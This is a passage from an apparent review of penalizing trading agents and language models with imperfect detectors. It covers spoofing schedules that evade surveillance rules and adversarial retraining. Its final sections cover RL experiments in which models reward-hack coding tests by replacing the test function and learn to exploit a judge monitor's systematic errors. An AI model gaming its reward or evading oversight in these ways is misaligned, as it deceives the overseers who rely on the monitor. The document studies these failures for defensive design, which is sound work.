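The search had optimized only against the rules, so the learned detector served as a held-out detector. It flagged every schedule that had evaded the rules, as a developer would want a held-out detector to do.

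The researchers then put all three detectors into the search and also let the program vary how much it traded. The program found no schedule that avoided all alerts. This is the study's best evidence that a penalty could work, since it suggests that a better detector can prevent the evasions that an optimizer would otherwise find.

The TradeGauntlet tests are limited evidence because Nandi and colleagues trained the learned detector on 600 sessions of random schedules from the same six-setting family that the search explored. The search could combine the settings in new ways, but it couldn't produce a different kind of manipulation. In practice, a developer doesn't know in advance which family of strategies an agent will search.

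The detector also relied most heavily on how often a trader used market orders, which, as the theory section explained, isn't what makes a fake order misleading. Every schedule in the family used market orders, and the search program had no setting to change this. Nandi and colleagues acknowledge that a manipulator who traded passively, or mixed in genuine quotes, could weaken the signal. Trading passively might even be cheap, since the schedules' losses came from their market orders, but a trader who waits for others can't be sure of trading in time.

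Because of the same feature, the learned detector might often flag honest traders who buy and sell at the market price. Many real investors trade this way, as did Byrd's honest policy, but none of TradeGauntlet's honest scripts do.

Other detectors have also depended on a convenient cue. In *ReguSim*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested language models as monitors for five kinds of market manipulation. When they removed names that revealed each trader's role, the monitors' F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by 8 to 18 percentage points.

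The search against all three detectors found schedules that gained several times as much as the earlier ones, mainly because they traded more. This can happen when an optimizer cannot escape a penalty. If every available schedule raises an alert every time, they all receive the same penalty of 100, so the program picks the most lucrative manipulation. An agent that could decline to trade would avoid this, because doing nothing scores zero. But an agent with an order to complete doesn't always have that option, and if a detector flagged everything the agent could do, the agent would have no reason to prefer milder manipulation.

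### False alerts

Nandi and colleagues set the learned detector's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of the honest sessions in its training data. It then flagged 15 of 500 new honest sessions, or 3%. All 15 came from the large market maker, which replaces its quotes often. A developer who looked only at the average would miss that the detector flagged about one in seven of this trader's sessions.

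Using all three detectors together raised the number of false alerts to 23 in 100 sessions of the large market maker. It caught no additional searched schedules, because the learned detector had already caught them all. A second detector might still help by catching strategies outside the family.

The hand-written rules flagged no honest traders in the table, but that result depends on which honest traders were tested. In a separate check, the researchers varied how often a legitimate market maker refreshed its quotes. The rules flagged it in 39 of 40 sessions at one interval and in none at a slightly longer one. The rules apply only to orders cancelled within a certain time, and the longer interval moved the market maker's cancellations past that limit. The researchers had also chosen the limit after seeing which manipulative examples it would catch.

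### Replaying the schedules on real price paths

Simulated prices in TradeGauntlet move less than real ones, which makes a schedule's results unusually predictable. Real prices in the Nasdaq data were two to four times as volatile over a minute. Nandi and colleagues therefore replaced the simulated underlying value with recorded prices, using 30 windows of about 12 minutes for each stock, and reran the same schedules without a gate.

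The gains barely changed, but the alerts returned in 16 to 23 of the 30 windows. Larger price moves had brought the displayed orders into positions the schedules weren't tuned for. Under the Microsoft and Intel responses, the schedules traded against their own orders and triggered the self-match rule. Under the strong response, the orders came close enough to the best price to trigger the spoofing rule.

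The researchers then repeated the search on the recorded prices. They trained on 20 windows and tested on the remaining 10, rotating the windows until they had tested on every window once.

| Price response | Old schedule's gain | Windows with alerts, of 30 | New schedules' gain | Windows with alerts, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 2.67 | 17 | 2.64 | 3 |
| Intel | 2.46 | 23 | −5.98 | 3 |
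| Strong | 9.73 | 16 | 2.70 | 4 |

The new search removed most of the alerts. The gain did not noticeably fall under the Microsoft response, but it fell by about 70% under the strong one. Under the Intel response the average gain became negative, but its interval, from −21.95 to 2.40, is too wide to conclude much more than that the search found no reliable gain.

Even the new schedules scored below zero on the search's own formula. Under the Microsoft response, alerts in 10% of windows subtract 10 tick-lots, which leaves a score of −7.4. Under the strong response, the score is −10.6. A manipulator facing that penalty would have done better to stay out of the market. This result favors the rules more than the 2,400 sessions without an alert do, and it comes from more realistic prices.

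Adding a gate with the looser cap changed the results again. The new schedules gained 4.41 under the Microsoft response and 1.93 under the Intel one, and triggered no alerts in any window. Every gate in this test also rejects orders that would trade against the trader's own orders, so it stops a manipulator from making a mistake that would have triggered an alert. This prevents some misconduct, but the firm loses an alert that could have led it to the rest.

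These results apply to schedules that can't react to the market. An agent that watched the price could withdraw its orders before they triggered a self-match, so the returning alerts are weaker evidence of how well a trained agent's evasion would survive in a real market.

### When an order limit guarantees zero alerts

A gate can also make an alert impossible. The aggregate rule, which detects groups of orders that add up to a large one, and the aggregate cap both measure the quantity a trader has resting on one side of the book. Nandi and colleagues proved that if the cap is stricter than the rule's threshold, the rule can never raise an alert about orders that passed the gate.

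Suppose the gate admits an order only if the trader's total remaining quantity on that side, including the new order, is at most $m$ times the usual depth of the book at that moment. The rule raises an alert if the quantity remaining when the trader trades on the other side is at least $k$ times the largest usual depth recorded for any order in the group. Let $d_j$ be the depth when the gate admitted the last order in the group. At that moment, the remaining quantity was at most $m\,d_j$. Afterwards it could only shrink, through trades and cancellations. When the trader trades on the other side, the remaining quantity $q$ therefore satisfies

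$$q \le m\,d_j \le m \max_i d_i < k \max_i d_i$$

whenever $m < k$, and the rule stays silent.

TradeGauntlet's default settings are $m = 2$ and $k = 3$, so the condition holds. In 40 sessions with the scripted probe, the aggregate rule raised an alert every time without the cap and never with it. The absence of alerts with the cap follows from the proof and would occur however poorly the rule recognized manipulation.

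The alert count also does not measure the harm that remains. With one of the threshold responses, the cap kept the tilt too small to move the price. The probe gained nothing and triggered no alerts. With a lower threshold and the same cap, the probe gained 48 tick-lots, again without triggering an alert.

The proof also implies that the aggregate rule could not have caught anything in 12 of the 24 searches, because they ran under one of the two aggregate caps. The clearest evidence about detection comes from the six searches with no gate, four of which found a substantial gain. Those four amount to 400 sessions of evasion rather than 2,400, which is still enough to show that the rules had gaps.

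The same issue arose when Nandi and colleagues let language models trade, as some retail brokers now allow. In 1,680 simulated sessions with Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, every alert was a self-match, and the gates eliminated all of them by rejecting the orders. A firm that looked only at alerts might think the models had become more careful, when the gate had simply blocked their mistakes. (When the researchers prompted Sonnet to devise manipulative strategies, it refused in all 240 rounds, so the searches say little about what a language model would do if it tried.)

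Order limits can still reduce manipulation, regardless of their effect on the number of alerts. Across the best schedules from all the searches, the looser cap removed roughly 37% to 44% of the gain, and the stricter cap removed roughly 59% to 67%. These figures are approximate because the researchers picked the best schedules after seeing the test results. When only orders near the best price could move that price, the looser cap removed 24% of the gain under the Intel response and none under the Microsoft response.

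This protection also harms honest traders. The stricter cap shut the large market maker out of the market almost entirely. The looser cap alone did it little harm, but combining that cap with a throttle, which temporarily blocks traders who cancel too many orders, cut its volume by 75% in hour-long sessions. A developer has to weigh that harm against a partial reduction in manipulation whose size depends on how prices respond.

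### Limits enforced during trading

Another approach is to build limits into the agent's training and also enforce them while it trades. Borjigin and He (2025), in *Safe and Compliant Cross-Market Trade Execution via Constrained RL and Zero-Knowledge Audits*, trained an agent to sell 100,000 shares in a day on two simulated exchanges. The agent could account for at most 10% of the trading volume in each interval and couldn't offer its shares too far below the market price. During training, it lost reward whenever it proposed an order that broke a limit. A program called a shield changed any such order to the nearest permitted one before it reached the market.

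The shield applies the limits to every order, whereas the Lagrangian method in the theory section limits an average and may allow occasional violations. Over 100 test days, the shielded agent never broke a limit. A second agent, also trained with penalties but trading without a shield, broke the limits 1.7 times a day on average. Its trading costs were only 0.10 basis points lower, a difference that was not statistically significant.

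Borjigin and He also switched the shield off partway through some runs. The agent soon began to exceed the limit when that was profitable, in one case selling about 20% of a minute's volume. The training penalties had not taught it to respect the limit without the shield, perhaps because they were too small. A developer who relies on a penalty alone should expect the same with a surveillance detector, though the violations may be much harder to see.

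The shield's perfect record is guaranteed by construction, like the zero alerts under TradeGauntlet's cap. This is less of a problem for the shield, because its limits are what the developer wants to enforce, and a program can check them exactly. A shield against spoofing, by contrast, would need a rule that identifies a deceptive order before it reaches the book, and if a developer had such a rule, the detector wouldn't have been the weak point. Borjigin and He had no rule against spoofing, and their agent could only sell, which also made self-matches impossible.

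The TradeGauntlet paper proposes adding cryptographic proofs that would let a regulator verify the agent's compliance without seeing its trades, but it only simulates this step and generates no real proofs. Even a working version would prove only that the agent had obeyed the limits written into it, so an agent could pass the audit while manipulating the market in ways those limits don't cover. A more promising response to such gaps is to update the detector as the manipulator adapts.

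## Simulation of retraining the detector against an adapting manipulator

In the TradeGauntlet tests, the search program adapted, but the detectors did not. Wang and Wellman (2020), in *Market Manipulation*, let both the manipulator and the detector adapt. Over three rounds, they trained a neural network to alter a spoofer's orders until the detector missed them, then retrained the detector on the altered orders. In each round, the newly altered orders almost always got past the detector before it was retrained, but by the third round they barely moved prices.

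### A generator, a detector and a simulator

Background traders in the simulated market learn from the order book, so fake orders can mislead them. For each session, Wang and Wellman produced the order streams of three traders under the same conditions. In half of the sessions, a spoofer buys shares cheaply, posts large misleading bids to push the price up, and then sells. In the other half, it pushes the price down. A control trader buys and sells by the same rules but posts no misleading orders. A market maker quotes on both sides around its estimate of the stock's final value.

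In one session, the spoofer and the control trader each bought a share at 99,908. The spoofer sold it at 100,102 and the control trader at 100,044, so the misleading bids raised the spoofer's profit by 58.

The detector is a recurrent neural network that reads an order stream and returns the probability that it came from the spoofer, altered or not. Training minimizes

$$L_D = -\sum_i \log D(x'_i) - \sum_i \log\big(1 - D(y_i)\big),$$

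where the $x'_i$ are manipulative streams and the $y_i$ are the market maker's. Confident mistakes are expensive. A score of 0.01 for a manipulative stream adds 4.6 to the loss, while a score of 0.99 adds only 0.01.

The generator, which does the altering, consists of two more recurrent networks. One compresses the spoofer's stream into a short list of numbers, and the other writes a new stream from that list. Its training minimizes

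$$L_G = -\sum_i \log\big(1 - D(G(x_i))\big) + w\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \lVert G(x_i) - x_i \rVert^2.$$

The first term, the adversarial loss, is large when the detector recognizes the altered stream $G(x_i)$. The second, the self-regularization loss, is the average squared difference between the altered stream and the original. Wang and Wellman set the weight $w$ to 1.

The generator's loss doesn't include prices or profit, and uses closeness to the original order stream as a substitute for preserving the stream's effect on other traders. Wang and Wellman adapted this idea from a method for making simulated images more realistic, which penalizes changes to pixels so that, for example, a simulated eye keeps looking in the same direction. The substitute is weaker for orders, because a small change to a stream could destroy its effect and a large one could preserve it.

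The simulator measures the effect after training. It reruns the session with the altered stream, keeping the other traders' arrivals and private valuations the same, and computes

$$\delta = \frac{P_{\text{altered}} - P_{\text{control}}}{P_{\text{spoofer}} - P_{\text{control}}}$$

from the average transaction prices since the spoofing began. This manipulation intensity is 1 if the altered stream moves prices as far as the original and 0 if it has no effect. Wang and Wellman raise negative values to 0 and lower values above 1 to 1.

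### Three rounds of evasion and retraining

Wang and Wellman first train a detector to separate the original spoofer from the market maker. They freeze it and train a generator to alter the spoofer's stream so that it evades detection. They then train a new detector on the original and altered streams together, freeze it, and train another generator, which again starts from the original spoofer. Each new detector is trained on the streams from all earlier rounds.

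The training set has 8,896 sessions and the test set has 2,048. The table shows the test results. Transaction risk is the trader's number of trades per arrival while it is manipulating. A spoofer wants to make no trades during this time.

| Order stream | Payoff | Manipulation intensity | Transaction risk | Flagged by existing detector | Flagged after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original spoofer | 411 | 1 | 0 | – | 100% |
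| First adaptation | 362 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.59% | 100% |
| Second adaptation | 310 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0% | 100% |
| Third adaptation | 303 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0% | 100% |
| Market maker | 121 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0% | 0% |
| Control trader | 324 | 0 | 0 | – | – |

(The entry for the original spoofer under retraining refers to the initial detector.)

A fixed detector offered almost no protection against an adapting manipulator. The initial detector caught every original stream but only about 12 of the 2,048 altered ones, and the retrained detectors did even worse against the next generator. The 100% figures after retraining were measured on new sessions from a generator the detector had already seen. Testing only on known manipulation would therefore have shown perfect detection in every round.

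Evasion reduced the spoofer's profit, however. Before adapting, the spoofer earned 87 more than the control trader, which bought and sold honestly. It earned 38 more after the first adaptation, 14 less after the second, and 21 less after the third. Neither deficit is statistically significant, so the results don't show that the spoofer did worse than the control trader, only that it no longer did detectably better.

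The first adaptation is the most relevant to a developer who never retrains the detector. The adapted manipulator kept 44% of the extra payoff and half of the price effect, with a detection rate below 1%. Spoofing stopped being worthwhile only in the later rounds.

The altered order streams lost their effect as their prices, sizes and balance between buying and selling moved toward the market maker's. More of the misleading orders were also filled, which left the spoofer with unwanted positions.

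*The Agentic Regulator* goes too far in describing the generator as forced to become an honest market maker. The third adaptation earned two and a half times as much as the market maker, and the retrained detector could still tell the two apart in every test session. The adaptation's payoff was much closer to that of the control trader, who speculates without spoofing.

The measured loss of effect may also be somewhat exaggerated. Of 30,000 simulated sessions, Wang and Wellman kept the 10,944 in which the spoofer had traded early on and had then moved the price at least ten ticks in its favor. This makes sense for collecting examples of successful spoofing, but it favors the original stream, whose success in those sessions may be partly due to luck that an altered stream wouldn't have. On the other hand, raising negative intensities to 0 makes even random price differences produce a positive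 average. This probably explains much of the market maker's 0.15 and suggests that the third adaptation's 0.22 is close to no effect.

### Would a profit-seeking manipulator keep more?

Wang and Wellman say that a cleverer form of adaptation might evade detection and remain more effective. This possibility is worth taking seriously because they trained their generator to copy one market maker while staying close to one spoofer, not to make money. A profitable strategy that resembled neither trader would have scored badly on both terms of the generator's loss.

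A trading agent rewarded with profit minus λ times the detector's score has neither restriction. It can imitate whichever kind of honest trader leaves the most room for manipulation, and choose a manipulation that fits that trader's behavior. Wang and Wellman's spoofer does worse when its misleading orders trade, but the market maker that Cartea and colleagues studied can profit from a tilted order book even when its large order trades. Behaving like a market maker therefore reduces profit much less for that kind of manipulation.

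Still, part of the result may carry over. A spoofer has to unbalance the order book, unlike a market maker who quotes evenly on both sides. If the detector measures that imbalance, a manipulator can lower its score only by giving up some of the manipulation's effect, however well it optimizes. Repeated retraining may have pushed the detector away from what the theory section calls incidental features, which are easy to change, and toward causal ones. This is a guess, because Wang and Wellman didn't examine what their detectors relied on.

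The generator also had an advantage over a trading agent, because this kind of adversarial training lets it use the detector's gradients, which show how each small change to a stream would alter the score. An agent trained by reinforcement learning receives only the score and may take much longer to find the same weakness.

An obvious next experiment is to replace the generator with a reinforcement-learning agent whose reward includes the profit it makes in the simulator. Tsaknaki and colleagues' method for finding profitable price manipulation is a plausible candidate, because it lets the agent choose trade sizes from a continuous range instead of a short list. If such an agent also lost its manipulative gains after a few rounds, the case for retraining would be much stronger.

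### Labels for an agent that can become honest

Replacing the generator creates a labeling problem. Wang and Wellman label all of the generator's output as manipulative because it always starts from a spoofer's stream, so by the third round the detector was learning to flag streams that moved prices little more than a market maker's. It may have been detecting some trace of the way the generator produces orders rather than anything that misleads other traders.

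Labeling all of a trader's streams as manipulative does no harm if the purpose is to identify disguised spoofers. But it could be self-defeating if the detector is used to penalize a trading agent, because the detector will learn to recognize the agent. The agent then receives the same penalty whether or not it manipulates, so it has no reason to stop.

The developer needs to label each stream by its conduct instead. The simulator can help by rerunning the day without the agent's misleading orders to measure their effect on the price. But a price effect alone isn't enough to label a stream manipulative, since Nandi and colleagues found a patient, legitimate market maker that gained more from such effects than their best manipulative schedule did. A workable label might combine the price effect with the test of whether the agent withdraws orders that are about to trade. Some labels would still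 be wrong, and in every round the agent would adapt to those errors as well as to the detector's.

The detector also needs examples of more kinds of honest trader. Wang and Wellman took all their honest examples from one market-making program whose settings hardly varied. They report no detection rate for the control trader, which is honest but looks nothing like a market maker.

### Alternating updates, cycling and forgetting

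In the simplest training loop, the agent trains against a frozen detector, the developer retrains the detector on the agent's latest streams, and the agent resumes training. If the agent trains for a long time between detector updates, it has time to exploit the frozen detector fully, as Wang and Wellman's generators did. If the updates are very frequent, the reward keeps changing before the agent can learn from it, and the agent's estimates of which actions earn reward are based partly on detectors that have already been replaced.

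Even with well-chosen turns, the agent and the detector can keep cycling. Suppose an agent can earn 6 by manipulating in disguise A or disguise B, or 3 by honest market making, which the detector scores at 0.15. The detector has one unit of suspicion to divide between the disguises, because more would flag too many honest traders. If the agent uses A, retraining on its latest streams puts all the suspicion on A. The agent then switches to B, which now scores 0, and the next retraining moves all the suspicion to B. The agent manipulates in every round at any penalty weight, although each retrained detector perfectly recognizes the streams it has just seen.

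As in the two-feature example, the cycle depends on retraining the detector without earlier streams. If the developer stores them and trains on old and new streams together, the detector gives each disguise a score of 0.5. Honest market making is then the best choice once λ exceeds 3/0.35, or about 8.6.

A longer list of disguises makes this harder. With three disguises, each scores a third, and λ has to exceed about 16.4 to stop the manipulation. With four, the agent manipulates until λ reaches 24 and then stops trading, because market making also has negative value at that point. The assumption of a fixed amount of suspicion is pessimistic, though, because Wang and Wellman's last detector detected the original spoofer and all three adaptations without ever flagging the market maker.

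Storing the agents is better than storing only their streams, because the developer can run old agents in new market conditions to produce fresh examples. With each round, old agents take up a larger share of the training data. After 50 rounds with equal shares, the newest agent supplies 2% of the manipulative examples, so the detector may be slow to respond to it. The developer can give recent agents more weight, but this risks bringing the cycle back.

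An agent trained against the latest detector may also forget what it learned from older ones and return to a strategy that one of them would have caught. The developer can guard against this by keeping the old detectors and sometimes using one to score the agent.

### Ensembles and populations

Byrd proposed guiding trading agents with an ensemble of detectors whose scores the developer combines. He suggested that regulators could recommend or require such an ensemble as a good-faith effort to prevent accidental manipulation.

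The way detector scores are combined makes a large difference. If three detectors give an order stream scores of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.80, the average is 0.30 and the maximum is 0.80. Taking the maximum keeps a high score that averaging would dilute when the other two detectors miss the manipulation, but it also accumulates false alerts. If five detectors each flag 5% of honest sessions, and their mistakes are independent, 23% of honest sessions will trigger at least one alert.

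The value of an ensemble also depends on how independent its detectors are. If each of five detectors misses 20% of new manipulation independently, all five miss only 0.03% of it. But detectors trained on the same examples tend to miss the same things, and in the worst case all five miss the same 20%. *The Agentic Regulator* therefore recommends independently designed oversight systems, each with its own logic and data source. For spoofing, one detector might use the trader's orders while another uses only price movements.

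An agent penalized by an ensemble's combined score still has an incentive to evade, because the ensemble acts as a single, more complicated detector. Picking one member at random for each episode changes little, since the agent then learns to keep the average score low. At least one detector has to stay out of the training loop for the final check. Its value depends on whether an agent that learns to evade one monitor also evades others, which the experiments with language models in the next section measure.

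Training against more diverse manipulators can expose more of the detector's weaknesses. Wang and Wellman trained one generator per round, so each detector faced one new style of evasion. A developer could instead train a population of agents that start from different strategies, imitate different honest traders and give profit different weights. If one of these agents exploits a weakness, the developer can discover it before the final agent exploits it. This takes considerable computation because every round requires training the whole population in the simulator. Many of the agents may also end up with the same strategy.

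### Strategies that nobody generated

The loop may settle to a point where no agent in training can both manipulate profitably and keep its detector score low. The training record doesn't show whether the detector now covers every strategy worth using or the agents have failed to find a remaining weakness. They could miss one because they have become too specialized in evading recent detectors, or because they are stuck near strategies that used to work.

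Here the detector has overfit to the agents it trained against. For the penalty to work, the detector must catch every profitable strategy that the finished agent could learn. Storing more past agents doesn't solve the problem if they all came from the same search method and set of possible actions. The near-perfect TradeGauntlet classifier had the same weakness because it was trained on the family of schedules that it later caught.

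The developer can test for overfitting by freezing the final detector and training new agents against it from scratch, preferably with a different algorithm, more training time and a wider choice of actions. Wang and Wellman's procedure amounts to this test in every round except the last. In all three of those rounds, the detector failed the test because it missed manipulation, though that manipulation became less effective each time. No generator attacked the last detector, so its 100% is the least informative figure in the table.

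Passing the test would give limited assurance. If 100 new agents all fail to evade the detector, the chance that another agent trained the same way would succeed is probably below 3%. This estimate doesn't apply to an agent trained differently, or to manipulation that the simulator can't represent. If the simulated traders don't react to a certain kind of order, no agent will learn to mislead them with it, and the detector's training data will contain no examples of it. Wang (2019), in *Studies on the Computational Modeling and Design of Financial Markets*, warned that a model trained on simulated orders may learn quirks of the simulator and fail on real data. She proposed using unlabelled real orders to make the simulated ones more realistic while preserving their labels.

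### Co-evolution in online promotion of crypto tokens

*Hide-and-Shill* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies co-evolution to a different kind of manipulation, in which people talk up a crypto token online to raise its price. The simulation has a "shiller" that writes misleading posts, followers that spread or answer them, and a detector that labels comments as manipulative or not. Language models play the shiller and the detector. The detector earns a reward for each correct label, and the reward is larger when the token's price moves more afterwards.

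Shi and colleagues' detector had an F1 score of 0.90, compared with 0.73 for a language model fine-tuned on labelled examples and 0.58 for hand-written rules. They also had a language model write 1,000 posts that avoided the usual promotional vocabulary. Their detector caught 892 of these posts, the fine-tuned model caught 689, and a detector based on the sentiment of posts caught 412.

These detection results are good, but they are weak evidence about what happens when both sides learn. The published training loop updates only the detector's parameters. The shiller's posts vary because a third language model reads the history of earlier attempts and writes new instructions for the shiller. This is a form of adaptation, and perhaps a realistic one, but the shiller isn't trained to evade the current detector. The 1,000 disguised posts didn't come from such training either, and the detector's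 training data included 5,000 disguised posts from the same language model.

The simulation also can't show whether evasion uses up the benefit of manipulating. Its prices follow the formula

$$P_{t+\Delta} = P_t\,(1 + 0.3\,S_t + 0.5\,M_t + \epsilon),$$

where $S_t$ is the sentiment of the posts, $M_t$ is how manipulative a language model judges them to be, and ε is random noise. A post that looks less manipulative therefore moves the price less by assumption. In Wang and Wellman's market, by contrast, the loss of effect comes from how the other traders respond.

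Shi and colleagues' figures for how fast the detector learned are hard to use because they conflict. In one passage they report that it reached 90% of its maximum reward after 182 episodes, and in another they report 1,200.

### Who could run the loop

A trading firm is in the best position to retrain a detector alongside its agent, since it controls the agent, the simulator and its own surveillance system. FINRA's *manipulative trading* guidance lists surveillance for spoofing and layering among effective practices. But the FCA's *Market Watch 79* (2024), a newsletter from Britain's financial regulator, discusses failures in firms' surveillance caused by problems with data and alert logic. A retraining loop would add another complicated system that can fail unnoticed.

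The firm's incentives are another difficulty. The loop produces a better detector but also a collection of agents that got past earlier detectors, and a dishonest firm could keep the agents and discard the detector.

A regulator or exchange could run the retraining loop without any firm's agent by generating variations of manipulation it has already seen. Wang (2023) presented this plan at FINRA in *Combining Agent-Based Simulation and Adversarial Learning to Detect Market Manipulation*. A generator would alter observed cases of manipulation, a simulator would test which variations still mislead other traders, and the detector would train on those. This would help a regulator prepare for new ways of disguising manipulation before traders use them, but it would still have to guess which strategies the firms' agents might learn.

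### Sharing the official detector with firms

The regulator could give firms its detector so that they can train their agents not to set it off. FINRA took a small step in this direction with its report cards on spoofing and layering. It explained that manipulators spread their activity over several markets or firms to make it hard for any one firm to see, and that an early warning would let the firm act before an investigation finished. The reports listed when the orders behind each alert arrived, their total size, and the best bid and offer in the market at those times, but not the thresholds that triggered the alert.

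The legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg (2019) argue in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* that people can game a decision rule only in a narrow range of situations, contrary to the common assumption that disclosure leads to evasion. The rule must rely on indicators loosely connected to what it is supposed to measure, people must be able to change those indicators, and the changes must lead to wrong decisions. They add that complicated machine-learned rules are often hard to game even after substantial disclosure, and that an authority can usually disclose part of a rule safely.

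A trading agent trained against a spoofing detector can meet all three conditions. Wang and Wellman's detectors relied on patterns that the generator could change, and after those changes they classified manipulation as market making. Making a detector more complex gives little protection against an agent that can learn from thousands of its scores.

Secrecy can also increase the error of a classifier designed to withstand gaming. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) call this increase the "price of opacity" in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*. The school from the theory section, for example, requires 69 books because it expects families with 50 to buy 19 more. If it keeps the requirement secret, a deserving family with 50 books may buy none and be turned away. Ghalme and colleagues give a condition under which secrecy is certain to increase error, and they recommend transparency in that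 case. Like that family, a market maker may not know the rule, and may stop quoting in situations where quoting is legal because it doesn't know what triggers an alert.

I think the regulator should explain its rules but not provide unlimited scoring. Explaining which conduct is suspicious, with examples, helps an honest firm design its agent and investigate its own alerts, but doesn't supply the many scores needed to train an agent to evade the detector. A firm that wants a score for training can use its own detector.

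The regulator could still offer a limited test. A firm would submit a finished agent, the regulator would run it in a simulator with a secret detector, and the firm would learn only whether it passed. Even a pass-or-fail result leaks information if the firm can try again. Suppose a manipulative agent has a 5% chance of passing. A firm that submits 20 independently trained versions has a 64% chance of getting at least one through, which it could then deploy. The regulator would have to limit resubmissions and trust an agent that passed after many failures much less than one that passed the first time.

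## Experiments outside trading: penalizing language models with imperfect monitors

Experiments on language models avoid two problems with the trading studies. Byrd had no independent record of which trades were manipulative, and Wang and Wellman didn't train their generator to make a profit. In the language-model experiments, researchers give a model a task with a loophole that earns reward without honest work, and subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a monitor (their word for a detector) flags an answer. A hidden test shows whether the model used the loophole.

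### Three tasks with loopholes

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) trains a model with 4 billion parameters on three such tasks. In the main one, the model writes programs to solve coding problems. A program earns 0.5 if it compiles and another 3.0 if it passes tests. The loophole is that the model can add its own version of the testing function, which replaces the real one. In the second task, the model answers medical questions and gets half the reward for agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. In the third, it writes short biographies, and a bonus for detail encourages it to invent facts.

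The training method compares 16 answers to the same problem and makes those with above-average reward more likely. Wong and colleagues ran each set-up ten times, with the problems in a different order each time. They counted a coding run as failed if answers that used the loophole outnumbered correct ones, or if the model almost stopped solving problems. Without a monitor, all ten coding runs failed.

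The experiments used two kinds of monitor. A judge is a larger language model that rates how suspicious an answer looks. A probe is a small classifier applied to the model's activations, the numbers its network computes while it writes. The model received a penalty of 3.0 for each flagged answer, but most runs still failed.

### Random and systematic errors

A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how well it would work. Two monitors, Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1, classified 86% and 85% of sample answers correctly, and each caught 67% of the answers that used the loophole. Yet models trained under GLM 5.1 used the loophole less than those trained under Qwen3 235B and solved more new problems (19.4% against 12.7%).

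Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy matched or beat real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, both at suppressing use of the loophole and at preserving what the model learned about coding. With random errors, every way of using the loophole carries the same risk of being penalized. A real monitor's errors are systematic, so some ways are less likely to be penalized than others, and the model can learn them during training.

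The answers that got past Qwen3 235B show some of this pattern. Among answers that used the loophole, the share with an explanation after the code rose from 5% without a monitor to 29% under the judge, which missed answers with these explanations slightly more often. The share with comments admitting that the code was broken or inefficient fell from 42% to 6%, and these comments made the judge more likely to catch an answer. Neither feature affects how well the loophole works.

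The list doesn't fully explain the evasion, though. The strongest correlation between a feature and the judge's accuracy was only 0.17. Answers that opened directly with code also became less common, even though the judge was more likely to miss them.

Adding random noise to a real detector's score wouldn't reproduce the advantage of the simulated monitors, because the systematic errors would remain.

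### When honest work earns more

Wong and colleagues compare expected rewards under a simulated monitor with 90% accuracy. An answer that uses the loophole earns 3.5 but is penalized 3.0 nine times out of ten, so it is worth 3.5 − 2.7 = 0.8 on average. An honest attempt earns 0.5 for compiling and another 3 if it solves the problem. The models solved about 35% of problems when use of the loophole took off, so correct solutions add an average of 0.35 × 3 = 1.05. False alerts on a tenth of honest attempts subtract an average of 0.30, leaving about 1.25.

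(The paper describes these false alerts as falling on correct attempts, but that would give about 1.45. The figure of 1.25 requires the monitor to flag incorrect honest attempts just as often, as a simulated monitor does.)

Honest work is therefore worth more only if the model is good enough at the task. The models started with a 20% success rate, at which an honest attempt is also worth 0.8, so the penalty gave them no reason to prefer honest work. This may help explain why easier problems reduced cheating. When the starting success rate was 49%, only 60% of the unmonitored runs failed.

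More generally, suppose the monitor flags a share $c$ of answers that use the loophole and a share $f$ of honest ones, and the model solves a share $p$ of problems honestly. Honest work then earns more if the penalty $w$ satisfies

$$w > \frac{3(1-p)}{c-f}.$$

This is the crossover condition from the theory section. Wong and colleagues don't calculate it for their real monitors, but they publish the detection rates. The last column below uses those rates and $p = 0.35$.

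| Monitor | Accuracy | Loophole answers flagged | Honest answers flagged | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 90% | 10% | 2.4 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 70% | 30% | 4.9 |
| Judge (Qwen3 235B) | 86% | 67% | 4% | 3.1 |
| Probe, high threshold | 67% | 13% | 1% | 16.0 |
| Probe, usual threshold | 76% | 51% | 10% | 4.7 |
| Probe, low threshold | 70% | 88% | 40% | 4.0 |

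With the usual penalty of 3.0, even before the model has learned any evasion, using the loophole increases its expected reward against every probe and leaves it roughly unchanged against the judge. A penalty that was too small is therefore enough to explain some of the failures. But the judge needs a much smaller penalty than the simulated monitor with 70% accuracy, so it should have done better. It didn't, which is good evidence that the models exploited the judge's errors.

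The formula also shows why systematic errors are so harmful. If the model finds a way to use the loophole that the judge never flags, $c$ falls to zero while $f$ stays positive. The judge then penalizes honest answers more often than dishonest ones, and raising the penalty makes honest work even less attractive.

### How strong the penalty should be

Wong and colleagues varied the size of the penalty, the monitor's threshold, and whether the penalty was fixed or proportional to the score. Small or infrequent penalties didn't suppress use of the loophole. It earned the models enough reward to outweigh an occasional penalty, so they didn't need to evade the monitor.

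The researchers then measured the ratio of the average penalty to the rest of the reward over the first 20 training steps. Runs with a higher ratio failed less often, with a correlation of −0.65. They also tended to show more of what the paper calls representation drift, in which the model's activations change so that the probe scores the same answer lower. This correlation was much weaker, at −0.24 (drift is negative when scores fall).

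The strongest setting doubled the penalty and made it proportional to the probe's score, and 40% of those runs collapsed. In the collapsed runs, the models wrote trivial programs, such as one that only printed a greeting, which didn't solve the task but got low scores from the probe. Once the monitor penalizes most serious attempts, a useless answer that escapes the penalty gets a higher reward than its group's average, so training reinforces it. The trading equivalent is an agent that stops trading because every useful strategy looks suspicious to the monitor.

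### Dropping flagged episodes

A developer can drop flagged answers from training instead of penalizing them, so the model learns nothing from them. This weakens the model's incentive to evade the monitor but doesn't remove it.

In a hypothetical group of 16 answers, nine use the loophole, and the monitor flags eight of them. The other seven are honest, and two of those are correct. The loophole answer that the monitor misses earns 3.5, the same as each correct honest answer. With a penalty of 3.0 for each flagged answer, the group's average is 1.06, so the missed answer is 2.44 above average. If the developer instead drops the eight flagged answers, the average of the rest is 1.63, and the missed answer is still 1.88 above it. Training reinforces the missed answer in both cases because it earns more than the average.

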